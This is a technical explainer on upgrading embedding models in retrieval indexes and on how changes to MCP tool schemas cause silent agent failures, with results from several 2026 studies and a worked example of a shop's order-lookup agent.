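Adapters are more useful when the old model is no longer available, as happened to developers who used Google's text-embedding-004. Operators then can't embed queries with the old model during the rebuild, so even an adapter with mediocre recall may be better than no vector search. Vejendla says his method can't be trained without the old model, but the index contains the old vectors of every document, so an operator who still has the matching text could use both to build the training pairs.

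An adapter with a good overall average can also fail on particular queries. Vejendla found that many of the adapter's errors involved rare names or documents on the border between two topics. In a synthetic test where the two halves of the documents had shifted differently, a single adapter recovered 85%, while two specialised ones recovered 94%. In the shop, a general adapter might handle questions about returns well but fail on the model number of an unusual kettle.

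### Re-ranking the old index's candidates

Window re-ranking uses both models for every query. If the shop had millions of articles, Maria's question would go through these steps:

1. The old model embeds her query, and the old index returns its nearest K′ passages, say 50. These are the window.
2. The system finds out which of the 50 already have a new vector and embeds the others with the new model.
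3. The new model embeds the query too and scores all 50 passages.
4. The agent receives the ten with the highest scores, and the system saves the new vectors for later queries.

Meanwhile, a background job embeds passages that no query has reached. The version that Zhao and colleagues tested also searches a small index of the vectors finished so far, so it can find new documents that never had an old vector. EmbedFlow, an open-source tool for window re-ranking, can first run the method on a sample of live traffic while users still receive the old results.

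If a relevant passage has no new vector yet and lies outside the window, the new model can't rescue it. The loss at a given depth is

G(K′) = M_new − M_window(K′)

where M_new is the new model's recall over the whole collection and M_window(K′) is its recall when it can choose only from the window. With K′ = 10, re-ranking can't change Recall@10 at all, because the same ten passages come back in a different order. For MiniLM and bge-base, the loss was therefore the full 0.0471 at ten passages, but it fell to 0.0094 at 25 and 0.0022 at 50.

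| Served to users, MiniLM to bge-base | Recall@10 | Share of new model's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes adapter | 0.412 | 46.8% |
| Best adapter of five families | about 0.56 | 64% |
| Old model, while a rebuild runs | 0.834 | 94.7% |
| Window re-ranking, 50 candidates | 0.878 | 99.7% |
| New model, after a rebuild | 0.881 | 100% |

Larger upgrades may need deeper windows. EmbedFlow's developer measured the loss with nDCG@10, a score that also rewards putting relevant documents near the top. On Natural Questions, a set of search-engine questions, upgrading from MiniLM to the much larger Qwen3-8B with a window of 50 lost 0.033 nDCG@10, and the recommended depth was 500. For a move between Qwen3's 4B and 8B versions, a window of 20 was enough.

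Users also have to wait while the system embeds the missing passages. With windows of 50, Zhao and colleagues found that an average query needed about 37 new embeddings. Embedding all 50 in one batch took 31 to 187 milliseconds, depending on the model. A background batch already running could add up to 665 milliseconds. An agent that searches 18 times for one task could face this delay 18 times, although later searches will often reuse vectors saved by earlier ones.

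### What a window costs

The main cost is the number of documents the system has to embed to serve a given number of queries. Let P(d) be the probability that a random query's window contains document d. After m independent queries, d has appeared in none of the windows with probability (1 − P(d))ᵐ. Averaging over all N documents gives the expected coverage, the share of the collection that at least one window has reached:

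E[cov(m)] = 1 − (1/N) Σ (1 − P(d))ᵐ

Each window contains K′ documents, so the probabilities P(d) add up to K′ and average K′/N. The function (1 − x)ᵐ is convex, which means that its average over several values of x is at least its value at their average. This gives an upper bound that needs only three numbers:

E[cov(m)] ≤ 1 − (1 − K′/N)ᵐ

Take a million passages, windows of 50 and 6,980 queries. The windows have 349,000 places in total. If each contained 50 random passages, some would overlap, and the expected coverage would be

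1 − (1 − 0.00005)⁶⁹⁸⁰ ≈ 1 − e^(−0.349) ≈ 0.295

The system would therefore embed about 295,000 passages. Zhao and colleagues measured coverage of 0.254 to 0.265, depending on the old model, so the bound was 11% to 16% too high.

The bound is too high because some passages, known as hubs, are close to many different queries. When a hub reappears in a window, the system reuses its vector instead of embedding it again. Suppose an index has four passages and each query's window contains one. If all four are equally likely, two queries reach an average of 1.75 different passages. If one has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, the average falls to 1.48.

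An operator can get a more accurate estimate by running past queries through the old index and counting how many windows contain each document. This requires no embeddings from the new model. In the experiments on ten pairs of text models, estimates from these counts were within 0.81% of the number of documents embedded at every stage.

Windows save the most up-front work in large collections. When Zhao and colleagues expanded a collection from one million passages to 8.8 million and kept the same queries, the number of passages in the windows grew by only about a quarter, and coverage fell to 3.8%. In a collection of 45,773 code functions with almost as many queries, windows of 25 reached all but 12 functions, so almost no work could be postponed. The shop is in a similar position, since the bound for its 3,000 passages and windows of 50 reaches 81% after only 100 queries.

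### Why reuse only postpones the work

Before the company can retire the old index, it has to embed all N documents with the new model, whether it uses a rebuild, an adapter or a window. A document without a new vector can be found only through the old index. Embedding on demand won't cover every document, because some never appear in a window, so the background job has to embed the rest.

The methods differ in when they do the work and in what results users get before it is finished. In the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, the window method had embedded 26.4% of the collection by the time it had served the test queries, and its recall was 0.0023 below the new model's. At the same point, a rebuild had embedded 3% and still had the other 97% to do. It was still serving the old model's results, with recall 0.0471 below the new model's.

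The old index can also speed up building the new graph, although every document still needs a new vector. *ResGraph* (2026) found that nearly all of a document's ten nearest neighbours under the new model lay within four links of it in the old graph, so the builder can look for new links there.

### Training a model to fit old vectors

Backward-compatible training can avoid re-embedding because it makes the new model's queries directly comparable with the old document vectors. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, introduced it for image search. Their old model consisted of an embedding network and a classifier that assigned each vector to a person. They trained the new network with two losses:

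L_BCT = L(w_new, φ) + λ L(w_old, φ)

Here φ is the new embedding network, w_new is its classifier, and w_old is the old classifier, which stays fixed. The second term rewards the new network for producing vectors that the old classifier can still classify correctly, and λ sets the term's weight. Simply training the network to keep each new vector close to the old one didn't work well enough.

Shen and colleagues required searches of the old vectors to be more accurate with queries embedded by the new model than with queries embedded by the old one, the same standard that Zhao and colleagues later applied to adapters. Their models met this standard in face recognition. But re-embedding with an unrestricted new model sets the upper limit on accuracy, so a company that keeps its old vectors may lose some of the accuracy the new model could provide. Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward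 Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, argue that the compatibility requirement can also make the new model significantly worse. They instead store extra information with each old vector, which later helps to convert it into the new model's space. This works only if the company prepares for an upgrade when it trains the old model.

Companies that buy embeddings can't retrain the models behind them, but some providers now sell models that are compatible with each other. According to Voyage AI's *voyage-4-nano* page, all four models in the Voyage 4 series share one embedding space, so a customer can index documents with the largest and embed queries with a cheaper one. Earlier generations don't share that space. Vercel, which offers access to the models, tells customers to re-embed everything when they move from Voyage 3 to Voyage 4.

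### Whether to migrate, how, and how deep to search

Zhao and colleagues turn their results into three decisions, which an operator makes before starting:

1. Is the upgrade worthwhile? The operator measures both models' recall on labelled queries. If the new model gains no more than a margin fixed in advance (0.005 in the paper), the company can skip the upgrade or do a plain rebuild.
2. Which method should serve users during the migration? An adapter qualifies only if it beats the old model by more than the same margin, and none did. The remaining choice is a window or a rebuild, and a rebuild is better if the windows would reach at least 99% of the collection anyway.
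3. How deep should the window be? The operator takes the smallest depth above ten at which the loss G(K′) is at most 0.01 and the window still keeps more than 0.005 of the upgrade's gain.

For MiniLM and bge-base, these rules gave a window of 25, with a predicted coverage of 14.9%. When the researchers tested this plan, quality fell by 0.0102, just over the limit of 0.01. They now recommend allowing an extra 0.006 for such errors, which raises the window for this pair to 50. The coverage predictions were more reliable, differing from actual coverage by less than 0.00004 on all seven pairs where a window of 25 reached the quality target.

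The first decision, whether to upgrade, can require embedding a large sample of the documents with the new model. On samples containing 25% of the documents, the rule reached the same verdict as on the full collection for 10 of 12 pairs, and smaller samples were less reliable. These embeddings are wasted only if the company decides against the upgrade. Results may also differ with collection size. With 8.8 million passages, the gain from one upgrade shrank from 0.0154 to 0.0099, while the gain from another grew from 0.0317 to 0.0545.

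Both papers measured retrieval, so neither shows whether an agent would answer more questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues note that they did not test languages other than English, long documents, search under heavy load or migrations that a company deliberately leaves unfinished. Their largest experiments used three model pairs and one window depth. In their main collection, people typically marked only one passage per query as relevant, so a relevant passage that nobody had judged counted as an error.

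The mix of questions can change the decision too. The main experiments treated all queries as equally common, but in practice a few questions often make up much of the traffic. When the researchers weighted the r-th most common question in proportion to 1/r^1.2, the 3,490 test queries carried only as much information as about 18 equally common ones. The rules then gave a different decision in 27 of 50 settings.

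## How tools change, and what agents do next

The shop decides when to re-embed its own articles, but the order tool may belong to another team or an outside company, which can change it at any time. Whether a change harms Maria depends on which definition of the tool the agent is using, how strictly the server checks calls, and what it returns when a call doesn't match the tool's current definition.

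### How often tools change

For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,869 repositories with remotely accessible public MCP servers from Smithery, a hosting platform, and tested each server once a week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The decline came mainly from "bad request" and internal server errors, which the researchers attribute to compatibility conflicts after updates. An operator would notice most of these failures, because the calls return errors.

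The second part of the study covers changes that leave a server running. Liu and colleagues compared 9,273 published versions of 515 servers, or about 18 per server. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and deprecated another 22.1%. On average, servers also gained tools and input fields, and their descriptions grew longer. The researchers ordered each server's versions by sequence, not date, so the results don't show how many changes an operator should expect in a month.

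In published packages, the most common changes were new tools and rewritten tool descriptions. Developers of hosted servers more often rewrote the description of a field or added an optional field, perhaps because this is less likely to interrupt a running service. None of the study's 18 patterns of change is specific to renamed fields. A rename would appear as one field removed and another added, so we can't tell from the study how common renames are.

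### One renamed field, four outcomes

Renaming the optional input field `order_number` to `order_ref` was the earlier example of a silent failure, but a renamed field can have other outcomes. If the agent already has the new schema, the model fills in the new name:

```json
{ "customer_email": "maria@example.com", "order_ref": "48213" }
```

The server returns the kettle and Maria gets the right answer. A conventional program would keep sending the old name until a developer edited it, but a language model writes each call from the schema in its prompt. Old wording elsewhere, such as a leftover example with `order_number` in the tool's description, can still mislead the model. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) includes such examples in its tests.

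In the second case, the agent still has the old schema and sends `order_number`, but the server rejects fields it doesn't recognise:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Unknown field: order_number" }]
}
```

This failure returns an error, but the message doesn't give the field's new name. Repeating the call won't help. The agent needs a more informative message or a fresh copy of the tool list. The model might also try to recover by leaving the field out. The server would then accept the call and return Maria's most recent order, which could be the wrong one, with no error.

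The third case is the silent failure from earlier, in which the server ignores the outdated field and returns the toaster:

```json
{ "order_ref": "48977", "item": "toaster", "delivered": "2026-09-30" }
```

The agent counts 60 days from 30 September and tells Maria that she has until 29 November, four weeks longer than she has. The reply does contain two clues, since both the order number and the item are wrong.

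In the fourth case, the input works but the server has renamed a field in its output. The delivery date, formerly `delivered`, is now `delivery_date`:

```json
{
  "order_ref": "48213",
  "item": "kettle",
  "ordered": "2026-08-05",
  "delivery_date": "2026-09-02"
}
```

A language model that reads this record will probably still find the right date. But the shop's code may shorten records before it adds them to the prompt. If the code copies only `item`, `ordered` and `delivered`, the model receives the order date but no delivery date. If the model then counts from 5 August, it tells Maria that her time ran out on 4 October.

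| Agent's schema | Server's behavior | Error | Answer to Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Accepts `order_ref` | None | Right |
| Old | Rejects `order_number` | Yes | Right only if the agent finds the new name |
| Old | Ignores `order_number` and uses a default | None | Wrong, unless the agent notices the toaster |
| New | Returns the date under a new name | None | Right from the full record, possibly wrong from a shortened one |

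The difference between the second and third cases depends partly on JSON Schema, the standard that MCP tools use to describe their inputs. JSON Schema lets an object contain fields that the schema doesn't list, unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to `false`. The shop's schema doesn't, so a server could check the outdated call against the new schema and find no error, because the email address is present and `order_number` counts as a permitted extra. If `order_ref` were required, the call would fail the same check, so renaming an optional field is more likely to cause a silent failure than renaming a required one. Strict schemas help only if the server enforces them, and many servers are lenient, like the research databases that ignored misspelt filters in Dip and colleagues' tests.

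The harm also depends on which default changes. A wrong order misinforms one customer, but some defaults control access to data. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server creates a public repository if a call omits the `private` field, while version 1.4 creates a private one.

The fourth case can also occur in a wrapper, the code that turns an existing database or service into a tool for agents. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* audited 15 biological databases that agents can use through a collection called ToolUniverse. It confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases and traced 52 to the databases' programming interfaces and 25 to the wrappers. The most common problem was missing data or fields. For example, the ClinVar database of genetic variants marks which submissions contribute to a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper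 dropped that mark, so an agent couldn't tell which submissions contributed.

Most of these were existing gaps rather than changes made after testing. The auditors also built their test cases around suspected faults, so 91 out of 198 is not an estimate of how often tools fail. However, the wrapper failures show how an output field can disappear before the agent sees it, and a rename could have the same effect in any wrapper that selects fields by name.

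### How an agent comes to hold an outdated schema

An agent can keep using an outdated tool list until the stored copy expires, unless its client acts on a change notice. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a client under the July 2026 specification receives these notices only through a `subscriptions/listen` stream that it has opened.

A client may also ignore a notice. In a forum thread titled *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user reported that Cursor's command-line coding agent ignored such notices and kept the old tool list until the user restarted the session. This is one user's report about one product, but it shows that an agent can have an outdated schema even when the server follows the rules.

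Even an agent with the newest schema can send a request to a server that still uses the old one. The July release of Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so each request is now self-contained and any copy of the server can answer it. The request includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, but not the version of the tool schema that the model read. Suppose the order company updates its ten servers one at a time. The agent might fetch the new schema from an updated server and then send `order_ref` to one that still expects `order_number`. If the older server ignores unknown fields, Maria gets the toaster again. A rollback to the previous version could cause the same problem on all ten servers at once.

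### Whether agents notice

If the server returns the toaster, the agent is the last safeguard before Maria gets a wrong answer. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how often agents notice such problems. The experiment used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated environments include a file system, travel booking and share trading. Software between the agent and its tools introduced one fault per trial:

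- a timeout
- a missing tool
- an error about an unknown field, as if someone had renamed it
- a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item removed

Other trials had no fault. Six models ran each task twice under each condition, and two of them repeated everything with an extra instruction, for 1,920 trials in total. Kraishan left out 226 trials because the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

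A separate language model then judged whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. It received the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether the trial contained a fault. Its verdicts matched Kraishan's on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both classified. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

| Condition | Treated as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
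|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Rejected field name | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that came with an explicit error, and the rate was nearly the same for all three kinds. They noticed only 58.8% of the plausible wrong values, and that figure slightly overstates how well they detect them, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked. The estimate for wrong values is also fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.7% to 71.2%, because the same 24 tasks recur throughout.

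No agent could catch every wrong value. If a tool returns a share price that is 20% too high and nothing else in the task mentions the price, the agent has no contradiction to find. The toaster error should be easier to catch because the reply conflicts with Maria's message.

Telling agents to check their tool results didn't help. For the repeated trials, Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check after every call whether the result was what it expected, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Both models in this test were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so another instruction or another model might do better.

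Models that reason at length before acting weren't better at noticing faults either. Kraishan compared each of three reasoning models with another model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they recovered about equally often. Only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference on both measures. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

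A study with newer models found even less awareness, but only among runs that had already failed. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the information given to ten models on 50 tasks. Half the tasks involved professional work such as banking and law, and half required several software applications. Each alteration removed, added or falsified something in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool definitions.

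The researchers read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task but failed the altered one. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In 13, its first visible mistake was to accept a false value and use it in later steps. These numbers can't be compared directly with Kraishan's 58.8%, because the 30 exclude runs in which the model noticed the problem and still solved the task.

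The ToolUniverse auditors similarly observed that their agent generally told the user when a database was unavailable or refused access, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete.

### What a rejected rename costs

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of the simulated environment with the state that the same model reached without a fault. Because language models vary from run to run, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, which is the natural benchmark for recovery. Agreement was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning, but 41.7% for three of the other models. After a rejected field name, agents matched a fault-free run in 59.2% of trials. The gap between 59.2% and 63.3% could be due to normal variation, but there was evidence of a small loss once the analysis accounted for differences between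 models.

A rejected rename does little lasting harm in these data, mainly because the experiment made it temporary. The error occurred once, and then the tool accepted the old field name again, so an agent could recover by repeating the call. The error message also identified the field as the problem. Trials with a rejected rename still averaged 1.85 extra steps, more than any other kind, and 31.7% of them ended at the limit of 15 tool calls, compared with 23.2% of fault-free trials.

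A real rename lasts, but if the agent fetches the new schema, the problem is over and the result should resemble Kraishan's. If the agent can't find the new name, it has effectively lost part of the tool, and the missing-tool trials are probably a better guide. Only 39.9% of those trials ended in the expected state, the one clear drop in the experiment. Kraishan attributes the drop to the fact that retrying can't bring back a missing tool.

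A mismatch that lasts for the whole task can also increase token use when the agent eventually succeeds. Xu and colleagues give an example of a false tool definition in which the agent sees a tool called `search-code` but the server accepts only `search_code`. They measured the extra token use for one model, Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High. Across all kinds of alteration, its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average than successful runs on the original tasks, and successful runs with false tool definitions used the most. The median run used hardly more tokens than before, so the increase came from a few very long runs, and an operator who tracked only the median would miss it.

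The 60.4% recovery figure for plausible wrong values leaves out the failure that matters to Maria, because Kraishan's measure compares what the agent did to the environment, not what it told the user. Looking up an order doesn't change the shop's database. If the agent reads the toaster's record and gives Maria the wrong deadline, the final state is the same as after a correct answer, so the trial counts as a recovery.

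### When the agent has the new definitions

Up-to-date definitions prevent the stale-copy failures in the trace, but they don't guarantee the same results as before. Liu and colleagues tested this with 201 tasks on 123 MCP servers. The average task gave the agent about 26 tools and took four or five calls. Claude Opus 4.5 changed the servers in rounds, each time choosing one type of edit, such as adding a tool or rewriting a description, and modifying the code while trying to keep existing functions working. A second model generated test cases to check that the edited tools still worked.

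Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers, with the servers after three rounds of edits, and with the servers after five rounds. They always received the current schemas and descriptions. DeepSeek-Chat, a language model, scored each run from 1 to 10 on how well it fulfilled its task.

| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
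| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The other six were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3.5. The first three models in the table had almost equal scores on the original tools, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell much less than the other two when the tools changed. Testing only on the original tools would not have shown this difference. The weakest models' scores hardly changed, probably because they were already failing many tasks.

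In the three strongest models, errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%. Invalid calls and wrong choices of tool did not increase significantly, so badly formed calls don't explain the losses. This fits the first case in the trace, where a model with the current schema uses the new field name. But new wording can also lead the model to solve the task in a different way.

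In one example, an agent used a tool that finds train tickets between two cities. It originally entered the names Beijing and Shanghai and received tickets for all their stations. An edit then added to the departure field's description that another tool could look up station codes. City names still worked, but the agent now looked up the codes first and searched only one station in each city. Every call succeeded and the new description was accurate, but the agent missed most of the trains and its score fell from 10 to 5.

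Across the benchmark, the most harmful edits added tools or rewrote tool descriptions. Adding a tool was associated with a loss of 0.96 points, adding one and adjusting the descriptions of related tools with a loss of 0.90, and rewriting a tool's description alone with a loss of 0.81. Removing a tool was associated with a loss of only 0.13 points, and removing fields or replacing a tool made almost no difference. These estimates are rough because the researchers divided the change in score equally among the edits when a server had several, and because the editing model selected which edits each server received.

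Xu and colleagues also found that descriptions matter, though in a much smaller sample of 67 altered tool definitions, tested with Hunyuan-3-High. False descriptions lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. In one case, a file-reading tool was falsely described as able to open only certain types of file. The tool still worked, so the model received no error that might have revealed the mistake. But the drop for false descriptions represents only four of 19 tasks, and the other two drops represent about one task each.

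Added tools did the most damage in Liu and colleagues' experiment and the least in Xu and colleagues'. The kind of tool added may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues added tools that worked, so an agent could follow a new route and end up with a worse answer. The tools Xu and colleagues added didn't exist on the server, so an agent that tried one could discover the mistake.

Liu and colleagues also ran 86 of the tasks on 50 real past versions of servers. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the past ones, and both Claude models lost points too. The researchers treat this as confirmation of their main result, but it doesn't show that updates make agents worse. The agents did worse with the older tools, which may have been less capable.

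A more general explanation is that tasks suit the tools they were written for. The researchers created the tasks using the original servers and discarded any tasks an agent couldn't solve, so almost any edit could make the remaining ones harder. That limits what the benchmark can show about updates in general, but deployed agents are in a similar position. The shop wrote its agent's instructions and chose its test cases using the original order tool, so even a sensible change to the tool can make the agent less suited to it.

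All of these results depend on the models tested. Kraishan used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and two versions of Qwen3, and the strongest models in Liu and colleagues' study also have successors. Xu and colleagues tested two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its original score and Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8%, compared with an average of 21.8% across all ten models. On the tasks with several applications, they lost 12.6% and 11.6%, compared with an average of 26.4%. Only a quarter of the alterations concerned tools, so these figures don't measure tool changes alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both released newer models since.

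### Saved procedures that refer to old tools

Some agents keep notes, which developers often call skills, on procedures that worked and reuse them in later tasks. The shop's agent might have a note to find orders by filling in `order_number`. After the rename, this note is wrong even if the client has fetched the new schema, and the model has to choose between two conflicting names.

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such notes survive changes to tools. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains and six successive versions of the tools. Between versions, it renames functions or fields, adds fields, splits a tool into several or merges several into one. The old tool sometimes stays available beside its replacement and sometimes disappears. The benchmark also makes some descriptions incomplete or out of date, but every task remains solvable.

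In the first version, agents with notes from any of four automatic methods did better than an agent without notes. The advantage was less reliable in later versions. With notes from a method called AutoSkill, the agent succeeded less often than the agent without notes in the third and fifth versions. Notes were sometimes especially harmful on tasks whose shortest solution had become longer, as can happen when an update splits one tool into two. On such tasks in the third version, agents using two of the four methods scored zero on a measure that combines success with the number of calls, while the agent without notes scored 11.1%.

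The average cost of outdated notes was much smaller. Qiao and colleagues built their own system for managing notes and tried three policies after the first version:

| Policy for notes | Success with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Success with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them unchanged | 33.9% | 39.6% |
| Rewrite them all for each version | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Update only what has changed | 36.8% | 40.8% |

Selective updates worked best for both models, but they beat unchanged notes by less than three percentage points. The selective system marks a note as inactive when the tools it needs have disappeared, and keeps it in case they return. With GPT-5.5, rewriting all the notes did slightly worse than leaving them unchanged, possibly because the new notes lost useful experience from earlier versions.

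GPT-5.5, running inside OpenAI's Codex agent software, had the highest success rate in the main comparison, at 42.3%. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 41.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 30.0%. These low scores don't measure drift alone, because agents also had to find the right tools in a large collection with overlapping functions and question a simulated user who revealed details gradually. The Codex agent found 90% of the tools it needed, but only 20% of the tools it retrieved were relevant.

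Still, outdated and overlapping tools accounted for part of the difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse when the researchers gave it every tool relevant to a task from all six versions than when they gave it only the relevant tools from the current version. Adding the correct sequence of calls to the current tools did not improve its results further. A company that keeps `find_order` running beside its replacement avoids breaking old agents, but newer agents then have two similar tools and a description that may not make clear which to use.

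## Checks that catch a changed tool

Comparing a tool's published definition with a stored copy takes little effort, but it reveals only changes to the text. To find a change in behavior, an operator has to call the tool and examine its replies. This check still misses any change that doesn't affect the replies to those particular calls.

### Comparing definitions with a stored copy

A hash is a short string that a standard function computes from a text, and practically any edit to the text changes it. When the shop tests its agent, it can save a hash of each tool's name, description and schema. The client then recomputes the hashes whenever it fetches the tool list and raises an alert if one differs. The code should sort the fields of each definition before hashing, because a server may send the same JSON fields in a different order.

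If the order server publishes its renamed field, this check catches the change as soon as the client fetches the new list. It also catches a rewritten description, even if no field changes. A hash of the whole list catches added tools too, which did the most damage in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Since a hash doesn't show what changed, the shop should also keep the list's full text.

After an alert, the client shouldn't keep using the stored definition. If the server has renamed the field, the old definition leads to the outdated call that returned the toaster. The shop can instead withhold the tool until it has rerun its test cases with the new definition. If the tool changes often, this could mean a lot of testing for harmless edits.

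Comparing hashes of a tool's definition misses any change in behavior that leaves the definition's text the same. If the definition covers only inputs, the server could return the delivery date under a new name without changing the hash. The check would miss an undocumented new default too. It can also give false reassurance while the owner is updating its servers one at a time.

### Validating calls and repairing them

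Software between the agent and the server can check each call against the tool's schema before sending it. If the call doesn't fit, the software gives the model a list of errors and prompts it for a new call.

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* tested a system of this kind, SchemaShield-Lite, on tool definitions that the researchers had altered in three ways:

- Description drift adds outdated examples with old field names, or rewrites the description in marketing language.
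- Schema drift renames or reorders the input fields.
- Candidate-set drift adds distractor tools whose descriptions overlap with that of the right tool.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 dialogues from DICE-BENCH and 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In DICE-BENCH, the model has to work out a tool call from a conversation among several people. The BFCL tasks were altered more heavily, with three distractors instead of one.

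SchemaShield-Lite first checks the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the call. If the model has left out the name, it chooses again from the visible tools. The model then gets one chance to repair the invalid call, using the conversation, a compact description of the tool, the call itself and the errors.

Repair raised accuracy from 0.717 to 0.813 on DICE-BENCH and from 0.580 to 0.805 on BFCL. In separate runs, the researchers tested whether a second attempt would have helped just as much without the list of errors:

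| Second attempt | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 0.590 |
| Same prompt again | 0.727 | 0.610 |
| Notice that the call was invalid, with a list of tools | 0.753 | 0.625 |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 0.813 | 0.795 |

Repeating the prompt is a weak control because the experiment ran at temperature 0, where a model mostly gives the same answer again. The third row is a better comparison, and it suggests that the model needs feedback on which part of its call was wrong.

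Some of the improvement has nothing to do with drift. On DICE-BENCH, the alterations caused 22 failures on tasks that the model had previously solved, and repair fixed 19 of them. It also fixed 10 tasks that the model had failed with the original definitions. On BFCL, repair fixed 33 of the 45 failures caused by the alterations, plus 12 tasks that the model had failed with the original definitions. Repair didn't break any call on the tasks that the model had originally solved.

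The extra calls increased token use by 33% on DICE-BENCH, where 16% of tasks needed repair, and by 47% on BFCL, where 32% did. In a later BFCL run, 27% of tasks needed repair. Each repair took 13.0 seconds on average, which added about 3.5 seconds to the average task.

To find out which alterations did the damage, the researchers applied each type separately to the 300 dialogues:

| Alteration | Original accuracy | Accuracy after alteration | Dialogues lost |
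|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 0.760 | 0.747 | 4 |
| Schemas only | 0.767 | 0.760 | 2 |
| One distractor tool only | 0.757 | 0.710 | 14 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.713 | 15 |

Original accuracy varied by three dialogues between runs, so the loss from renamed fields could be noise. The distractor clearly did more harm, but every dialogue originally came with just one tool, so adding a second made the model choose between tools for the first time. An agent that already has 30 tools might be less affected by one more.

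Renames probably did little damage because the model always read the altered schema. The shop's agent is in the same position if it has fetched the new definition. If it still has the old one, a validator that uses the same stored copy will accept `order_number`. A validator with the new schema will catch the mistake only if it rejects unlisted fields. The shop can enforce that rule in its own client even if the order server accepts such fields.

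The alterations were also synthetic. The researchers compared them with 11 changelog entries from Notion and Stripe. Six directly matched the synthetic changes to descriptions or fields, three resembled added tools, and two were larger redesigns that the experiment didn't cover. The comparison shows that such changes occur, but not how often.

Results for other models varied widely. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 0.635 to 0.845 on BFCL. Llama-4-Scout often omitted the tool's name, and repair fixed only one of its 11 drift failures. GPT-4o-mini fell only from 0.865 to 0.840, and its recovery to 0.860 could be chance. A company with a stronger model may therefore gain much less from repair than the Qwen results suggest.

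No validator of this kind can detect a well-formed call that is wrong for the task. Of the 85 calls in DICE-BENCH tasks that the model failed after the alterations, including tasks it had also failed before, 22 were valid but wrong. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, found a similar limit in a small pilot with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Machine-readable schemas led to fewer malformed calls than written documentation did, but they didn't reduce well-formed calls that were unsuitable for the task. The model completed no tasks with either format, so the pilot can't show whether better-formed calls lead to better results.

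### Replaying recorded calls

To check behavior directly, an operator can repeat a fixed set of calls and compare the replies with earlier ones. This is the same idea as a canary query for the index. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, describe a general method:

1. While the operator trusts the tool, software generates test inputs from its schema. They include boundary values, the permitted options, and calls with and without optional fields.
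2. The software makes these calls and stores the replies. It first removes 12 fields that normally vary, such as timestamps and request identifiers, then sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals to six places.
3. Later, it repeats a random selection of the calls and measures how much the replies have changed.

The distance δ between two single values is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. For two records a and b, let K be the set of all field names that appear in either. Their distance is the average over those fields:

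δ(a, b) = (1/|K|) Σ δ(a_κ, b_κ)

A field missing from one record counts as 1. Lists work the same way, with positions in place of field names.

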